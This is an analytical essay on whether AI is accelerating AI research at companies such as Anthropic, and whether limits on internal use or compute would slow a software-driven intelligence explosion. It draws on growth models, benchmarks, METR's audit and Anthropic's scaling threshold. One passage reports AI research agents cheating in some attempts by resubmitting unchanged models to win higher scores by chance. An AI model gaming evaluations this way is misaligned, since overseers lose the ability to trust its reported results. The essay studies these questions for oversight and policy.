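The result depends on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues adopt it as plausible and mathematically convenient, and acknowledge that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Limiting AI labour therefore has no effect in their model. They also compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same training methods, and found that the time horizon rises with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it does not test the assumption, because it does not show what produces better algorithms.

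In an appendix they add labour, with σ = 1, and find that halving compute growth would lower the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. (They give labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute. Swapping the weights would bring the figure slightly closer to 50%.) But labour in this model is human staff, which grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of what AI can do. If AI models did the research, every improvement in the algorithms would enlarge the labour force, and the dispute is about that feedback. METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic doubled its pace in a year also fits poorly with a compute-only model, unless the company's compute growth sped up by a similar amount.

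### How low the ceiling is

A bottleneck matters less if it limits progress only after a huge speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast AI software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's compute, giving labour and compute equal weight. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute.

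| σ | Top speed relative to today, equal weights | Top speed with two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.67 | 4× | 2.3× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

An often-cited estimate for American manufacturing puts σ between labour and capital at about 0.7, which with equal weights would limit AI software progress to five or six times its present speed. Forethought considers this limit implausibly low. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could redesign every experiment, stop bad ones early and optimise all the code, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly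 slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

This reasoning derives σ from a judgement about the top speed, so it is only as good as that judgement. It is also sensitive to the weights. Forethought considers even a limit of 30 times today's speed somewhat implausible. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a thirtyfold speed-up requires a σ of at least 0.89. Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

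### Small experiments that extrapolate

If tests on small models predict what will work on large ones, AI systems doing research can work with few chips. In Whitfill and Wu's version with frontier experiments, the ability to extrapolate from small models to large ones does not affect σ if it stays constant. But if AI systems became better at extrapolating than people, the same chips would yield more useful experiments.

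An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without well-known innovations from this period, and found that together the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the gains they could reconstruct, 88% on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of language network, to the transformer, and the other was a correction to how compute is divided between a larger model and more training data.

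The two cases support opposite conclusions about whether small experiments are enough. The transformer already beat the LSTM in models with under 30 million parameters, by a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a stricter one. Small experiments would therefore have shown that the transformer was better, and the widening gap would have given some indication of how much larger its advantage would be at scale. By contrast, the old recipe for dividing compute came partly from experiments that were too small. It did about as well as the corrected recipe within the range its developers had tested, and the difference in performance appeared only in larger runs.

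The benefit of a discovery also depends on the scale at which it is used. An AI researcher could find the next transformer using a few chips, but the company would need large training runs to get most of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect developers' choices, since developers who expected ever more compute had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute were fixed, they might look for different methods.

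Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations is more favourable to small experiments. About half could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or on eight H100 chips. The original transformer needed one machine with eight older chips. However, the catalogue counts only the experiments in published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at scale. It also weights minor adjustments the same as the transformer. If the trend in compute requirements continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

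Forethought notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, without an evident slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, under which more researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. A moderate bottleneck fits better, because the number of researchers rose a great deal over the same years.

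### Better choice of experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closest to testing this reply. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing pretraining data. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

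The best experts needed 2.3 times as much experiment compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months, so models have mostly become quicker at reaching a given result.

In the formula, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as raising *E* from 1 to 2.3. With *L* = 16 and σ = 0.5, output rises from 1.88 to 4.02. If a rule then cut AI labour to a quarter but let the model keep designing the experiments, output would fall by 27%. If the rule also required people to design them, output would fall by 60%. So even where compute is the bottleneck, the effect of a limit depends on whether it restricts the number of AI researchers or keeps the best model out of research altogether.

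The problems in the test were cleaner than real research because each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure the drop is real. The test also used only one chip, far less compute than a frontier cluster. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, which could mean that the gains will run out, though none of the human experts' submissions contained one either.

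Jaffe and Sherburn also tried directly substituting AI labour for experiment compute. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (units of text) or the current experiment had finished. It then got 1.38 times as much out of its compute, but the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it includes no gain. Extra thinking may replace some experiments, but not cheaply at this rate.

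Compute still seems to matter when AI agents do the research. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, runs by the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their compute budget, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This does not show that more compute would have helped the lower-scoring runs, because an agent may carry on for longer when its search is already going well.

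### More efficient code

AI researchers can also reduce the computing time each experiment needs by writing faster code. Testing this code doesn't require a full training run, because the resulting model is mathematically the same. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations were of this kind and used a negligible number of operations. Such work suits AI agents, which can quickly check whether the output is correct and how long it took. Some of it still requires many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run across many chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

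These gains have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can improve at most twofold. They expect AI to produce growth spurts that stall when the easy part of the system has improved and the rest has not. Faster code also reduces the compute needed for training, but if the company uses the freed compute for larger training runs, it can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. It can run more only if it limits the size of its models.

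### Which input to limit

The table shows how much research output falls at the earlier company (*L* = 16, *E* = 1, equal weights) when a rule cuts one or both inputs to a quarter.

| σ | AI labour cut | Experiment compute cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 74% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 64% | 19% | 75% |

If small experiments extrapolate well, or AI models can replace most of them with reasoning, the company is closer to the bottom row and AI labour is the input to limit. More efficient code also favours limiting AI labour, because AI researchers would respond to a cap on experiment compute by running more experiments on each chip. If new methods need testing at frontier scale, the company is closer to the top row, and limiting experiment compute has a far larger effect.

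The evidence does not single out one row. *TasteVal* shows that AI labour can already save some experiment compute, so a σ near zero seems unlikely for small-scale research. It provides much less evidence about methods whose benefits appear only in large runs. Whether compute is the bottleneck may also change during a takeoff. If σ is somewhat below 1, a limit on AI labour would have a large effect while that labour is scarce, but a smaller effect as each chip becomes able to run more AI researchers.

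A company can also respond to a limit on AI labour by moving the freed chips to experiments, or to a limit on experiments by moving them to AI labour. A cap on total research compute prevents this, and its effect on output is the same whatever σ is, so it is the safest choice for a regulator who does not know where the bottleneck is. It is also the bluntest, because a cap that covers all work on making models more capable restricts training runs too, and limiting internal use was appealing because it let training continue.

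## Experiments and staff surveys on AI help with research tasks

The growth models need a figure for how much research labour AI supplies, because the slowdown from any limit on internal use depends on that amount. Evidence comes from studies that timed software developers with and without AI, experiments that gave AI agents research to do on their own, and surveys in which AI companies asked their staff how much the models helped.

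### METR's trials with software developers

From February to June 2025, the nonprofit METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers chose and described tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research*. The slowdown no longer applies to current tools, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

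METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred them. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

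This can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial finds a saving of 10%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 65 hours to 42.5, a saving of 35%.

Time per task also became a poor measure once developers ran several agents at once. A developer who takes 4 hours to do a task by hand finishes five tasks in 20 hours. If agents take 5 hours per task but the developer can supervise three at a time, the developer finishes twelve tasks in the same 20 hours. The trial would record a 25% slowdown even though the developer completed 2.4 times as many tasks.

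In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would prevent them from withholding tasks, but even more developers would probably refuse to take part. Studying records of finished work requires no volunteers. Epoch AI has done this with OpenAI's public Codex repository, where in a small but growing share of workdays, one developer produces what would take more than 24 hours without AI.

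### What staff report about themselves

AI companies also survey their own staff and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and in broader risk reports. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey in arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and in May criticised the survey for having too small a sample, questions that were too coarse, and poor framing. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

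METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key fields. But it objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. This is the more important objection for takeoff speed, because staff who are already working twice as fast may still unanimously answer "no" when surveyed on whether a model can replace a researcher.

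Even accurate reports of faster work may overstate the benefit. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value of their work. People who can work faster also take on less important tasks, such as building a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. If value lagged behind speed by the same proportion at Anthropic, the fourfold speed-up that its staff reported with Mythos Preview would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times. This conversion is rough because both numbers are based on people's impressions.

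### AI agents as researchers

Tests that give the whole job to an AI agent don't need self-reports. Around the launch of GPT-5, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that in 2025 models did better than people for the first two hours on METR's RE-Bench, a set of self-contained AI research problems, and then fell behind. More recent models make progress for longer. In the *TasteVal* experiments, which allowed 40 hours of chip time, Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their solution after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

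In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a job closer to a company's daily work. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they believe. The researchers chose ten that public benchmarks can measure and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce them in small open models.

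Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then wrote up a new method as a short paper. After another model checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

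The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore get 0.25. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

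For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

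Their other comparison is more informative about whether agents need human direction. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

These agents were more diligent than original. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach from the existing literature. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

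In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. Sonnet thus improved a stronger model on a small scale, although it was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score.

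All of this was safety work, but like much capability research, it involved choosing data, training a model and reading off a score. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents will improve capabilities faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

### Choosing between proposals

A company also has to decide which ideas should get compute before it has any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

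Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the best models at long practical tasks. Almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

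The human standard is less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached the higher figure by keeping only choices the researchers were very confident about and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the ones the researchers preferred would have turned out better.

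Models have had similar trouble outside AI safety. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked eleven frontier models to judge pitches for management research, and the models barely beat chance. Models fine-tuned on journals' publication decisions did better. An AI company might be able to do the same with records of its own past projects, in which case this weakness could disappear fairly quickly.

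The agents in Chen's study could do well without this kind of judgement because they could try all 150 methods instead of predicting which was best. Each trial took half an hour on one chip. This doesn't work when one trial takes a large cluster several weeks. The company then has to choose in advance which methods to try, based on little more than the proposal and past experience.

*TasteVal*, where the best model needed less compute than the human experts, falls between the two cases. Its models had to use judgement to choose experiments, but they got a score after each one and could adjust. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current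 trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical experiments, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This does little harm in a quick test, but a company that scaled up a lucky result could waste a large training run.

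A limit on internal use would therefore hurt most in work where experiments need few resources and are easy to score, since a company without agents could try far fewer ideas. It would matter less for choosing large projects, where people still seem to have better judgement than models. Ordinary office work also remains difficult for models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

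### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Many AI researchers had anticipated this gap between carrying out research and judging it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and executing them, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce plenty of both.

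Participants broadly agreed on the direction of progress. Seventeen described models that would first become good at coding and then gradually take over AI research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path there through steady improvements, while academics more often thought that major obstacles remained. This difference may come partly from what each group sees at work, but selection and incentives also matter. People who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. One PhD student said that academics who raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion risk being taken for crackpots.

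They were also divided about whether companies would release models that can do AI research. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. The paper's more detailed breakdown is more cautious because it includes only the 20 who gave a clear answer. Half of them expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

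In twelve of the interviews, participants mentioned the advantage of keeping a model from competitors, and in ten they mentioned that chips serving customers can't be used for research. In ten, they raised the need for revenue and investment, which favors releasing models. The interviews predate the agents of 2026 and include only those who chose to take part, out of 182 people Field and colleagues invited. They are better evidence of how people in the field reason than of how common each opinion is.

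### From a faster task to a faster company

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, such as meetings or deciding what to try next. The table shows how long the same work takes as coding gets faster.

| Speed of coding | Hours of coding | Hours of other work | Total hours | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1× |
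| 2× | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1.33× |
| 3× | 6.7 | 20 | 26.7 | 1.5× |
| 10× | 2 | 20 | 22 | 1.82× |
| Instant | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2× |

By Amdahl's law, a researcher who spends half their time coding can at most double their overall speed, however good the coding model gets. Going from three times to ten times the coding speed raises overall speed by about a fifth. To get past the limit, AI has to take over some of the researcher's other work. If better models made half of that other work instant too, the limit would rise from 2 times to 4.

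The limit also assumes that each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, when code is easy to produce, a researcher might run a test instead of thinking for another day. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. If code and other work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, so that each can partly replace the other, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. With fixed proportions, the researcher in the table would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa's estimate also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when agents write most of them.

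A shortage of compute can limit the company's progress even if every researcher becomes faster. Suppose AI lets a team prepare 100 experiments a week instead of 50, but the team can still run only 50. The extra experiments help only if the team can pick out the better half in advance, and *TASTE* suggests that the models that wrote the extra 50 would not help much with that.

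## Records and audits from inside AI companies

Faster engineers do not guarantee faster progress, so a more direct test is whether a company's models are improving faster than before. Outsiders can judge this only partly from released models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and OpenAI published a record of its pretraining going back to GPT-3.5. Both companies have also made claims about the share of their research that AI now does.

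### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team used about 15 interviews with employees and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they neither requested nor received access to those models, so the assessment is based on records and conversations.

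Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. This is unfortunate, because a regulator who capped research compute would need the same check. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

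### The estimate of a doubled pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

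| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the index's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The harder the unsolved tasks are assumed to be relative to the solved ones, the more a model must have improved to go from 80% to 90% on a benchmark. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. This uncertainty grows as models approach full marks, which they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks.

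METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before late 2025, which would make its later progress look fast by comparison.

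Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with the Mythos models and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The newer internal models lie too high for that pattern. Curves without a lasting change in pace are still possible, however. When Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated, it compared several shapes, including one in which reasoning models have a separate trend from older models.

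### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A doubled pace supports the claim about internal use only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the share is 80%, then without AI help Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice, which is 40% slower.

That calculation is probably wrong to treat the causes as separate amounts that add up. If AI agents are useful partly because new staff know how to direct them, some of the gain comes from the two together. The 80% also includes help from every model the staff use, including those sold to customers, so a rule that barred only the newest model from research would remove less than that.

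METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though growth in experiment compute could be part of the cause. Hiring is harder to rule out, since one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and METR calls its own judgement substantially uncertain.

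The timing makes it harder to attribute the acceleration to AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. For Anthropic's account to hold, the other causes must have faded, or stopped adding anything new, at roughly the time AI began sustaining the trend. This could well have happened, since a burst of hiring, for example, gives only a temporary lift. But it is a more complicated explanation than AI simply doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that would help an outsider check it.

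Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much research labour AI would have to supply to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute growth stays the same, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

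Labour is only one input to better algorithms. Suppose progress on algorithms is proportional to labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5, so that the two matter equally. Improving algorithms three times as fast with the same compute then takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour, with a wide margin on either side. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. That is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

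The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the effect of a complete ban on internal use. With a tenth of the labour, algorithms would improve at 1/√10, or 32%, of their current speed, so their contribution would fall from three units to 0.95. Adding the one unit from compute gives total progress of 1.95 units, down 51% from the current four. This is slightly below the old pace of two, because the company would be back to human labour with harder problems left to solve. The 51% loss is higher than the 40% that follows from METR's attribution because this estimate credits AI with the entire doubling.

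### Bottlenecks and redactions

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If that is right, it counts heavily against the view that a shortage of experiment compute makes extra AI labour nearly worthless. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell whether chips, human judgement or something else came closest to being one.

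Anthropic also withheld key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founder and responsible scaling officer, agreed that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded that reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

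Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the evidence. Insiders therefore have more data than the public, but no decisive measurement.

AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore comes mainly from people working with AI and is well short of what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement.

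### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven progress

Anthropic had set itself a test for this situation before METR arrived. The test is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for automated research is reached if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if one year brings as much progress as two years would at baseline.

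For the second route, the doubling is measured against both the progress Anthropic would expect without much AI help and the fastest sustained progress it had seen without it. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic adds that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, which is consistent with Cotra's arithmetic.

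In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, because its best task-based tests could no longer show improvement.

The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because the public wording was literally correct but a reader would have taken it to mean something like 1.5.

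METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra interprets the later assessment as meaning that Anthropic has since crossed it.

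Anthropic's own position moved quickly over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Mythos Preview | Well short of a sustained doubling caused by AI |
| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | Amended securities filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
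| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Threshold met |

The last two entries are compatible. Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. The rule makes sense because a benchmark score reflects research from months earlier, so a company that waits for the scores will act after progress has already sped up. Anthropic admitted in the 2 November filing that it had not noticed one earlier acceleration until it was over.

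This expectation is weaker evidence than a measurement, though. The filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the speed-up Anthropic expects from them, and Anthropic withheld the forecasts from METR's readers. A company about to sell shares may also have mixed motives for announcing that its research is speeding up, since the announcement attracts investors as well as warning them.

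Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to using Claude less. Zinner describes plans to record critical development activity, have AI check the records for security threats and worrying behaviour, and do more security research and alignment assessments. So the determination has not led to the cut in internal use that would test the claim.

### What code and research shares measure

Anthropic reports two other numbers that seem to bear directly on how much research AI does. The first is the share of its code that Claude writes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. In its October securities filing, Anthropic put the share at over 90% for September.

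A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of faster research, because Claude could write all of a company's code while the researchers waited just as long for their experiments. The amount of code is somewhat more informative, and Kwa tried to estimate a speed-up from it. Under the simplest assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic means that output per researcher rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Research also needs compute, so Kwa converts this figure into the company's pace of research with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

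The result depends on how valuable the extra code is. In METR's trial from early 2025, ten developers' code was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might have very little value. The table applies both corrections and holds compute fixed.

| Assumption about the eightfold code | Useful code | Output per researcher | Pace of research |
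|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 1.5 times as wordy, half of little value | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

Eight times the code could therefore mean anything from a modest gain to nearly a doubling. Kwa estimates about 2.5 times the output per researcher, and thinks a figure below 2 would need very large corrections. These estimates cover the second quarter of 2026 and exclude AI's contributions besides code. They agree reasonably well with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling.

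Anthropic estimated that Claude, with people supervising, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the company's chart and calls the change over the past twelve months a paradigm shift.

The change is certainly fast, but it is hard to convert into a research speedup. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. But the rest has not stayed at its old pace, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. On the other hand, some of what Claude leads may be work nobody would have done otherwise. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic also used its own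 models to rate who led each piece of work, so errors in those ratings affect the figure.

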